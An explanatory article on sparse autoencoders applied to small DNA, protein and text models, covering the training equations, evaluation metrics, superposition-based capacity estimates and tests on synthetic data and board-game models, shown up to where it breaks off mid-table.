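# Sparse autoencoders on small models: what they find and what that says about expressive capacity

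## What a sparse autoencoder does and what counts as success on a small model

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to rebuild the internal activity of another network, called the subject model. It has a long list of units, called latents, between its input and output, and training keeps all but a few of them at zero on any given input. Researchers hope that each latent will then stand for one recognisable thing, such as a word, a topic or a binding site on a protein. Interpretability researchers applied the method to small language models in 2023. By 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Others have since tried it on networks that read DNA or proteins, some of which have only a few million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

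It is not obvious whether sparse autoencoders should work on networks that small. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) asked if the method could find meaningful units in a model with "fewer parameters and potentially less expressive capacity". Expressive capacity is what an architecture of a given size could represent or compute under some setting of its parameters, regardless of the setting that training produces. They answered yes for one small DNA model. How much that result shows depends on what counts as finding meaningful units, for which researchers use several quite different tests.

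### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes its input as tokens, which are word fragments for text, single nucleotides for the DNA model that Guan and colleagues studied, and single amino acids for proteins. At every layer, the model has a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, and the length of that vector is the layer's width. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, researchers usually take activations from either the residual stream or the MLP block. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The MLP block is a part of each layer with its own hidden units, which are what people usually mean by neurons.

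Interpreting a layer one neuron at a time is difficult because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the subject model itself represents. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones. If each feature has its own direction and few features occur together, the slight overlaps cause little interference, and each neuron helps represent many features. The number of features a layer can represent this way depends on how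 rarely they occur together.

Several researchers disputed the superposition hypothesis in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder latents. In October Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its famous examples of polysemantic neurons. Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones represented broader concepts rather than mixtures of unrelated ones. A smaller network had one neuron for cars, for example, where a larger network had many for particular kinds of car. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.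 Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, attributed one dominant role to most neurons in a 35-billion-parameter model, though they grant that some are genuinely polysemantic.

This evidence comes mostly from models far larger than the small ones considered here, and some evidence suggests that size matters. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured the share of neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, that share was 37.9% for the smallest model and 21.5% for the largest. By this measure, neurons in the smaller model were less selective. Even the smallest model had 270 million parameters, so the dispute remains open for networks with a few million.

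### The equations, with a worked example

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the standard form. Take an activation vector $x$ of width $d$, and let $n$ be the dictionary size, meaning the number of latents. The researcher chooses $n$, usually as a multiple of $d$ called the expansion factor. An encoder turns $x$ into latent activations $z$, and a decoder turns those into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

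$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(E(x - c) + b)$$

$$\hat{x} = Dz + c$$

Here the encoder matrix $E$ has $n$ rows and $d$ columns, the decoder matrix $D$ has $d$ rows and $n$ columns, $b$ and $c$ are biases, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of $D$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

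The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations times a constant $\lambda$. The penalty makes the loss grow with activation, so training favours reconstructions that use few latents. Without it, a dictionary wider than the activation vector could copy its input and reveal no structure. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, also fix the length of each latent's direction, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

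The L1 penalty has a side effect, which is that it pulls all activations towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(E(x - c)), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

The researcher now sets the number of active latents directly and has no $\lambda$ to tune.

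Suppose the width is 2 and the dictionary has three latents, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. Let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, and let all biases be zero. For the input $x = (2.0, 0.3)$, the encoder takes the dot product with each direction, which gives 2.0, 0.3 and −1.44. ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so $z = (2.0, 0.3, 0)$, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ exactly. The loss is then just the penalty, which is $0.1 \times 2.3 = 0.23$ with $\lambda = 0.1$. Training can lower this loss by pulling the active latents towards zero, which makes the reconstruction slightly less accurate. An encoder bias of −0.05 reduces them to 1.95 and 0.25. The squared error rises to 0.005, but the penalty falls to 0.22, so the total drops to 0.225. A TopK encoder with $k = 1$ would keep the 2.0 unchanged and discard the 0.3, for a reconstruction of $(2.0, 0)$ and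 a loss of 0.09.

The same dictionary also shows why the method depends on sparsity. Three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another. When only the third feature is present, at strength 2, the activation vector is $(-1.2, -1.6)$ and the encoder correctly returns $(0, 0, 2)$. When the first and third features are both present at strength 2, their vectors partly cancel to give $(0.8, -1.6)$, and the encoder returns 0.8 for each instead of 2.

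### Which models are small

The smallest subject models come from biology. Guan and colleagues used HyenaDNA-small-32k, which was trained on the human reference genome and replaces a transformer's attention with an operation that needs less compute. Its exact size is a little unclear. The weight file in LongSafari's public copy, *hyenadna-small-32k-seqlen-hf*, is 16.3 MB, enough for about 4 million parameters at 32 bits each, while *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) gives 6.6 million. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) studied ESM-2-8M, a protein model with about 8 million parameters. The text models range from the one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues through Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, one of the models on which *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 200 autoencoders.

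| Subject model | Input | Width where studied | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA-small-32k | DNA | 256 | Third layer studied |
| ESM-2-8M | Proteins | 320 | Six, all studied |
| One-layer transformer | Text | 512 (MLP neurons) | One |
| Pythia-70M | Text | 512 (residual stream) | Several studied |

Small size is a concern in Guan and colleagues' question, but it also has an advantage. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly because it probably has fewer features, so a dictionary they had enough compute to train might cover them all. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 16 million latents.

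### Five meanings of "it works"

A researcher who reports that a sparse autoencoder works may mean that it reconstructs activations well, that it is sparse, that people can interpret its latents, that the latents match expert labels, or that changing a latent changes the subject model's output in the expected way. An autoencoder can be better than others by one of these criteria and worse by another. For example, Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs at a given sparsity but was substantially better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents.

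The basic measure of reconstruction is the mean squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$, and one minus that ratio is the variance explained:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) describes it in words as the fraction of the original variance that the reconstruction preserves. A high value can still hide damage, because the small part that is missing may be the part that the subject model relies on. Loss recovered addresses this. The researcher runs the subject model untouched, then with the reconstruction in place of the activation, then with the activation set to zero, and records the cross-entropy loss each time (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token). In the notation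 of *Shaped SAEs* (2026),

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{rec}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{clean}}}$$

With losses of 5.0 for the zeroed run, 3.2 for the reconstruction and 3.0 for the untouched model, the score is (5.0 − 3.2)/(5.0 − 3.0), or 90%. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with the 4,096 latents they studied most closely.

However, a poor autoencoder can still score well on loss recovered. Setting the whole residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder scored 98.2% on GPT-4 by this measure, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Scores from an MLP block and from the residual stream are also hard to compare, because zeroing them does different amounts of damage.

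Sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of latents active on one token. Karvonen and colleagues give 20 to 200 as the typical range, but those figures come from work on wider models and need care on narrow ones. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the model's width, and 200 is close to HyenaDNA's width of 256. At the other extreme, an unlimited dictionary with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation vector its own latent, but nobody would learn anything from it. Some latents also go dead, meaning that they stop activating (Gao and colleagues' cut-off is 10 million tokens without activity). Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die, so a dictionary can have far fewer working latents than its nominal size.

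Readability is harder to measure. Bricken and colleagues had an annotator rate neurons and latents without knowing which was which, on a scale that, by Cammarata's account, ran to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it. The median for latents, scored over separate ranges of activation strength, was 12. For larger numbers of latents, researchers use an auto-interpretability score. A language model is given text on which the latent is active and writes a description, and then the same model or a second one predicts from the description alone where the latent will be active in new text. Cunningham and colleagues report the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In one Pythia layer, it was 0.55 for a latent described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it, and −0.11 for one described as "actions performed by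 a subject or object". Karvonen and colleagues report the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions, so figures from the two papers are not on the same scale. Gao and colleagues warn that scores of this type can be high even when the description is far too broad. A latent that was active only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" got a high score for the description "stop".

Biology offers a firmer standard, because databases record what many stretches of DNA and protein do. To measure annotation match, the researcher picks a threshold, counts the latent as on above it, and compares the on positions with the labelled ones:

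$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

$TP$ counts positions where the latent is on and the label applies, $FP$ counts positions where the latent is on but the label doesn't apply, and $FN$ counts positions where the label applies but the latent is off. Guan and colleagues fixed the threshold for counting a latent as on at 0.15. Simon and Zou scaled each latent to a maximum of 1, tried five thresholds from 0 to 0.8 and kept the best.

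Simon and Zou also changed the definition of recall. One of their latents is active on two positions in a type of enzyme domain hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but its recall, counted by amino acid, is 0.011, so its F1 is about 0.02. They therefore count recall by domain, treating a domain as found if the latent is correctly active anywhere inside it. This raises the same latent's recall and F1 to 1.0. The rule seems reasonable for a latent that is more specific than the label, but it is lenient, since one correct activation per domain is enough for full recall.

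An F1 score is also hard to interpret without the frequency of the label. A latent that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the label's frequency $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. Adenine makes up roughly 30% of the human genome, so an always-on latent would score about 0.46 on it. For a binding site that covers 1% of positions, the same latent would score 0.02.

No such database exists for text, and the nearest substitute is sparse probing. The researcher takes a labelled set, such as positive and negative reviews, picks the one or few latents whose average activity differs most between the classes, and trains a simple classifier on those alone. High accuracy from a single latent suggests that the latent corresponds to the labelled concept.

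The remaining measure is a single latent's effect on the subject model's behaviour. In ablation, the researcher removes the latent's contribution and watches how the predictions change. In steering, the researcher fixes the latent at a high value, and in patching, replaces its value with the one it had on a different input. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that was active on apostrophes, the prediction that fell most was the "s" that often follows one. Bricken and colleagues explain that such results are stronger evidence because the autoencoder trains only on activations, never on their later effects. If those effects fit the latent's description, the autoencoder cannot have merely picked up that fit from the text.

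None of this directly shows whether an autoencoder has found the right features, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six common benchmarks, mainly on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B and on artificial activations with 16,384 known features. Scores on two of them, which measure the effect of ablating latents on classifiers, could get worse the longer an autoencoder trained, so researchers should not rely on them. A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable. Auto-interpretability scores were fairly stable from run to run, but Chanin could not check them against the known features because the artificial activations contain no language.

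### Latents, features and capacity

A latent's existence depends on the autoencoder and the activations it trained on, so it doesn't show that the subject model learned anything. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, repeated the analysis, and still got latents for single tokens such as "span" and "file". Simon and Zou did the same with ESM-2-8M and got hundreds of latents for individual amino acids, though none for the database's biological concepts. The input already contains the current token's identity, and even a network with shuffled weights passes it along.

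Saying that the subject model has learned a feature is a stronger claim, because it means that training produced a representation of that property. Two kinds of evidence support this claim well: the latent has no counterpart in a randomised control of the sort just described, and intervening on the latent changes the output as its description predicts. A good F1 score is weaker evidence because the score is the same whether the pattern comes from the model or straight from the data.

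An architecture's capacity is what it could compute under any setting of its weights, and training reaches only one of those settings. If the trained model represents a feature, that proves the architecture has the capacity to represent it. Failing to find a feature doesn't prove the architecture lacks that capacity, because other weights might represent the feature, and the autoencoder may have missed it in the trained model.

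Guan and colleagues start from a doubt about capacity and conclude that compact gene models can learn structured representations. If a model has learned a feature, it has the capacity to represent that feature. But finding a latent isn't enough to show that the model learned the feature, and some latents need more supporting evidence than others. Amino-acid latents appeared in the shuffled protein model, so a latent that is active on every cytosine could well appear in a DNA model that had learned nothing.

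## How many features a small network can hold

Researchers can estimate a network's capacity from its width, its number of parameters and some assumptions about features, without training an autoencoder on it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven meanings of "capacity". The three that matter most for small models are how many features a layer can store, how many it can compute from other features, and how many bits the weights can hold.

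### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input $x$ is a list of artificial features, each of which is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into a vector $h$ with fewer dimensions than there are features, then tries to rebuild the list:

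$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

The number of features the network stored depended on how rarely they were active. When all five features were always active, the network gave each of its two dimensions to one of the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

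Overlapping directions cause interference, meaning that an active feature makes others look slightly active or inactive. Suppose two features share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. If only the first is active, at strength 1, the readouts are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. If both are active at strength 1, they cancel and the network recovers neither. The ReLU lets small positive interference through. A negative bias can remove it, but also slightly lowers the values of features that are actually active.

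Training therefore tends to give perpendicular directions to features that often occur together and opposite directions to features that never do. The four letters of DNA, for example, never share a position, so a network could store all four in three dimensions, as the corners of a tetrahedron, without losing information. When Elhage and colleagues' network lacked room for two features that usually occurred together, it stored their combination and discarded the difference between them. The combined feature resembles the broader concepts that Cammarata found in smaller image models.

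### The interference calculation

Two random directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative. The typical overlap is 0.063 at width 256 (HyenaDNA-small-32k) and 0.028 at width 1,280 (the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2). If $k$ features are active at strength 1, their overlaps with another feature partly cancel, so they add noise of about $\sqrt{k/d}$ to that feature's readout. For $k = 10$, the noise is about 0.2 at width 256 and 0.09 at width 1,280.

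Noise of 0.2 can cause errors because a layer has to read many features at once. Suppose a layer stores 5,000 features in random directions, ten of them are active, and the next layer treats a feature as present if its readout is above 0.5. If the noise is normally distributed, the number of absent features that wrongly pass this threshold on each token is as follows.

| Width | Typical overlap | Noise with 10 active features | False alarms per token |
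|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.063 | 0.20 | 28 |
| 320 | 0.056 | 0.18 | 12 |
| 512 | 0.044 | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| 1,280 | 0.028 | 0.09 | 0.00004 |

False alarms outnumber the features actually present at width 256, but occur on fewer than one token in 20,000 at width 1,280.

Training can improve on random directions, but only to a degree. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses the Welch bound, a classical result that the largest overlap between any two directions is at least about $1/\sqrt{d}$ when there are many more directions than dimensions $d$. Training can affect which features interfere with each other, but it can't reduce every overlap below about that level.

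How many features does that leave room for? Suppose a layer stores $m$ features and each is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens. On average $pm$ features are active at once, so the noise is $\sqrt{pm/d}$. Keeping it at 0.2 allows

$$m = \frac{0.04\,d}{p}$$

At width 256, this gives about 1,000 features if each is active on 1% of tokens and about 10,000 if each is active on 0.1%. At width 1,280, both numbers are five times as large. Elhage and colleagues likewise found that, in their trained networks, doubling the width doubled the number of features learned. So a small model should have room for thousands of rare features but far fewer common ones. If it can't fit them all, it should leave out those that help its predictions least.

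This seems to conflict with the common claim that a layer can store exponentially many features. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) derives a capacity exponential in $d/k$ when that ratio is large, but it holds the number of active features constant as the total grows. If each feature instead has its own fixed frequency, adding features means more are active at once on average, and capacity grows only linearly.

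The figure of $\sqrt{k/d}$ also describes typical noise, and the noise on particular inputs can be much worse. If ten overlaps of 0.0625 all had the same sign, the error would be 0.63. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out the width needed to keep the error small for every combination of $k$ active features out of $m$. If a linear map reads the features back, a width of order $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and they proved that a much smaller width is not. With non-linear decoding, a width of order $k \log(m/k)$ is enough. For 10 active features out of 10,000, the two expressions come to about 920 and 70, a large gap, though these are not actual widths because the theorems leave out constant factors.

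That gap matters for sparse autoencoders because their encoder is a linear map followed by a simple activation function. Garg and colleagues proved that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear readout doesn't greatly increase the number of features it can recover. A narrow layer might therefore store more features than an autoencoder can cleanly separate, even if a better decoder could separate them.

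### Computing with features is harder than storing them

A useful model must compute new features as well as store and pass along existing ones. For example, a CpG site in DNA is a C followed by a G, so detecting one means computing the AND of "the last letter was C" and "this letter is G". One neuron can do this for inputs that are 0 or 1, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 only when both inputs are 1. But with one neuron per AND, a layer can't compute more ANDs than it has neurons.

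Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how to compute the ANDs of many pairs of inputs with shared neurons. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and becomes active if at least two of them are on. The AND of a particular pair can be read off by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs. Few inputs are on at any time, so other pairs rarely disturb this average. They proved that a network of width $d$ can imitate a logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$ if it alternates such layers with layers that clean up the accumulated error. A network of width 256 could then hold about 4,100 features, and one of width 1,280 about 46,000.

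*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) also derives an upper limit by counting. If an architecture can perform any task in some large family, each task needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must contain at least as many bits as it takes to specify the task. For $m'$ pairwise ANDs, this takes on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits. A layer with $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. Using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants, this is about 8,200 features for 256 neurons and 159,000 for 1,280. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit.

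These results depend on the strong assumptions that features are either on or off and that only a few are on at once. Hänni and colleagues' deep networks are also allowed to fail on a negligible share of inputs. For small models, the most serious limitation is that the theorems describe growth as networks become very large. In the simplest version of Hänni and colleagues' construction, the proof requires a width of order $(\log m)^8$ divided by the square of the permitted error. For 1,000 inputs, $(\log m)^8$ is about 5 million even before that division, while using one neuron per pair would take only 499,500. The proof wasn't meant to give the smallest possible network, but it offers no guarantee at a width of 256.

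How the counts grow with width is probably more informative than the counts themselves. Increasing the width from 256 to 1,280 multiplies the number of computed features by 11 under one formula and 19 under the other, compared with 5 for stored features of fixed frequency. If this holds at small sizes, a narrow model's main weakness is combining features rather than storing them. It could represent single letters and short motifs but still have trouble with many different rules for combining motifs.

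Experiments suggest that small trained networks can compute in superposition, though perhaps not by the methods used in the proofs. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network with fewer neurons than features that learned all 100 features about equally well. This required training on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes heavily. The best alternative that didn't share neurons had 26 times the loss. On the pairwise-AND task, *Compressed Computation* (2025) found that trained networks learn dense circuits, unlike the sparse ones in the proofs.

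Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear readout can recover all the pairwise ANDs of a layer's inputs from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. Being able to read a combination of features from a layer is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that combination.

### Capacity in bits per parameter

Another approach is to measure how much information a model can memorise. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies with randomly chosen details, such as birth dates and employers. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate from a model's accuracy how many bits it needed to store. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 times. Storing each weight in 8 bits didn't lower the 2-bit figure, but using 4 bits reduced it to 0.7.

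In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity by training models on sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn. The researchers calculated the information in the dataset, subtracted the number of bits still needed to encode it with the model's help, and took the highest result over many dataset sizes. The models held an average of 3.5 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit. One model, close in size to the biological models, had 6.86 million parameters and a width of 256, and held 25 to 27 million bits.

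At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 million parameters can hold 16 million bits, or 2 megabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the main estimate from Morris and colleagues, it can hold about 29 million bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at up to 2 bits each, so such a model could memorise roughly 0.5% of it at most. Morris and colleagues suggest that once a model can no longer memorise its examples one by one, it has to share information between them, which leads to general patterns. If they are right, training a small model on a whole genome should favour reusable features.

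Counting bits also gives a rough limit on how many rules a model can contain. Specifying an arbitrary pair of inputs from a set of 10,000 takes about 26 bits. If an 8-million-parameter model used all its memory for such pairs, it could hold between 600,000 and 1.1 million. Real features share structure, so each might take fewer bits, but the model also needs memory for everything else it does.

A network's capacity could be higher than these figures. Training may not find the best weights, so Morris and colleagues describe their measurements as a lower bound. The only firm upper limit is the size of the weights themselves, 256 million bits for 8 million parameters at 32-bit precision. The bits-per-parameter constants come from language-model transformers, not from models of DNA or proteins, and they vary even among transformers. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), the same kind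 of experiment gave only 0.78 bits per parameter for small models, which would lower the estimate for 8 million parameters to about 6 million bits.

Training data also affects how much a model can store. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 20 times less useful information, even when they had seen each piece 100 times. If long, uninformative stretches of a genome act like junk, a DNA model could store far less than 2 bits per parameter about the features biologists care about. That is a guess, since the experiment used English text.

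### How loss falls with width

If interference limits what narrow models can do, it should raise their prediction error. In a model of width $d$, the overlap between feature directions is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Squared error depends on the square of the overlap, so the loss from interference should be proportional to $1/d$. Liu and colleagues confirmed this in toy networks that stored nearly all of their features in superposition, for a wide range of feature frequencies. They then tested four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After they subtracted the part of the loss that doesn't depend on size, the remaining loss fell as width to the power of −0.91, close to the predicted −1.

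Later work partly supports this prediction. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds the Pythia models consistent with it, but their range of sizes is too narrow for a firm conclusion about width. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports a steeper exponent of 1.3 in toy networks with widths of 32 to 512, a range that includes the small models considered here. Depending on the exponent, the loss from interference would be four to eight times as high at width 256 as at width 1,280.

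This may not carry over to biological models. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps between token directions in the output layer. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so those directions must overlap. The four letters of DNA and the twenty common amino acids in proteins can fit into 256 or 320 dimensions without overlap. Superposition in these models would have to involve more abstract features inside the network, and the output layer gives no information about those.

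### What a discovered feature shows about capacity

An autoencoder can add a lower bound to these estimates. If a model with 8 million parameters represents 100 different features in one layer, its architecture can hold at least those 100 together. The rough estimates above are in the thousands even at a width of 256, so finding a few hundred features in a small model wouldn't be surprising and wouldn't show that the model is near its limit.

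The researcher chooses the number of latents, so that number doesn't measure the subject model's capacity. On a layer of width 256, an expansion factor of 8 gives 2,048 latents and a factor of 64 gives 16,384, even though the subject model is the same. Counting only the latents that seem meaningful is better, but Shi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can split one feature into several latents, so even this count can be higher than the number of features.

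In principle, the activations could reveal the right dictionary size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, if even one entry is removed from the true dictionary, the smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many entries to describe the activations exactly for some input. A researcher could look for the size at which this happens. But the proof requires perfect reconstruction and features that occur in every combination. In practice, autoencoders always leave some error, and many biological features, such as the four letters of DNA, never occur together.

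## Tests on small systems whose features are known in advance

Capacity estimates don't show whether a sparse autoencoder can find a network's features, but researchers can test this when they already know what it should find. In the simplest tests, they invent a set of features, add them together to make artificial activation vectors, and check whether an autoencoder recovers them. In more realistic tests, they train a small network on a task such as a board game, where they know what the network should need to track.

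### Planted features in artificial data

Conjecture, an AI safety company, described an early test on artificial data in its 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The researchers drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as features, then made about 15 million activation vectors, each a sum of about five of them. They made some features more common than others, and some pairs more likely to occur together. To score an autoencoder, they found the latent closest to each feature's direction and averaged the cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

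A simple autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the directions well, and the strength of the penalty could vary about tenfold without much effect. The dictionary needed at least 512 latents, one per feature. Scores stayed high up to about 4,096 latents, so on data like these, a researcher who doesn't know the number of features can safely overestimate it.

The method worked less well on a real language model with 31 million parameters and a width of 256. Conjecture enlarged the dictionary until some latents went dead, and from this estimated that the model had about 100,000 features. According to the interference estimate given earlier, a layer of that width can hold that many only if each is active on about 0.01% of tokens. Conjecture later suspected that it hadn't trained the autoencoders for long enough. Its results on a much smaller language model, with 64 neurons in the layer it studied,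 looked more like those on artificial data.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a harder test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The most common feature is active in 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%. On average, 34 features are active at once. The $\sqrt{k/d}$ formula gives a typical interference of about 0.21, compared with 0.14 in Conjecture's data. About two-thirds of the features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is, just as every golden retriever is a dog.

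They trained five types of autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents, and treated every latent as a detector for the planted feature closest to it. The best type, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. But with one latent per feature, 4,096 latents can cover only a quarter of the features. In a later test on the same data, Chanin assumed that the autoencoders learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent ones. This is plausible because leaving out a rare feature adds little to the average reconstruction error. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that dictionaries trained with too few latents also tend to have latents that mix several features.

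Linear probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples to detect one property from the activation vector, did better than the autoencoders. Probes for the 4,096 most frequent features had an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contained information that the autoencoders failed to separate. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned a threshold for each probe but counted a latent as on whenever its activation was above zero.

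They also varied the data to see what makes recovery harder:

- **Correlation.** Stronger correlations between features raised the variance explained but slightly lowered F1. This fits earlier evidence that autoencoders merge features that often occur together.
- **Varying strength.** When the strength of each feature varied more, the latents' directions became more accurate but F1 fell, because weak activations are hard to tell apart from interference.
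- **Rarity.** Making all the features rarer left the ranking of the autoencoder types broadly the same.
- **Width.** Packing the same features into fewer dimensions, down to 256, had an odd effect on the matching pursuit autoencoder, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each from the vector before choosing the next. Its variance explained rose while its F1 fell.

The matching pursuit autoencoder was fitting the overlaps between features instead of the features. So good reconstruction in a narrow layer is weak evidence that the latents are correct.

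In all these artificial data, researchers put the features directly into the activations, but a trained network might never learn some of the features in its data. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) allowed for this by training a network on simulated gene-expression data, which record how active each gene is in a cell. The simulation starts with 100 hidden variables that stand for gene programs. Technical noise shifts their values, each of 40 cell types switches off about 70% of them, and the activity of each of 20,000 simulated genes is the sum of about ten of the resulting values. Schuster trained an ordinary autoencoder to compress the 20,000 gene counts into a much shorter vector, then trained sparse autoencoders on that vector.

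Recovery depended on how directly a variable affected the gene counts. With a compressed vector of 150 numbers, the best latents had a correlation of 0.74 with the final program values, averaged over four dictionary sizes. Schuster calls this recovery nearly perfect, which seems generous. For the original values, before noise and cell type changed them, the correlation was only 0.19. The compressed vector held less information about the original values, but that explains only part of the drop, because independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, reached 0.50. Even on the final values, the sparse autoencoder barely beat principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, which reached 0.72.

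Larger subject models reproduced the gene counts better but seemed to retain less about the variables furthest removed from the counts. Schuster tested dictionary size on a smaller simulation with three hidden variables and a width of 4. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty did best with 20 to 200 latents, where each variable had between one and five matching latents. With TopK autoencoders, the number of duplicate latents grew rapidly with dictionary size.

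### Chess and Othello

Board games allow sparse autoencoders to be tested against known answers on networks that learn from data. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two transformers with eight layers and a width of 512, one trained on chess and one on Othello. The Othello model has 25.3 million parameters. The training data contained only lists of moves, but predicting legal moves requires some knowledge of where the pieces are. They therefore looked for latents that correspond to a particular piece on a particular square, which gives 768 properties in chess and 128 in Othello.

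They used two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage is the F1 of the best single latent for each property, averaged over all the properties. Board reconstruction can combine several latents. For each property, it finds every latent that indicates the property with at least 95% precision, and predicts that the property is present if any of those latents is on. The score is the F1 of the whole predicted board. The table gives the best results for piece positions.

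| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
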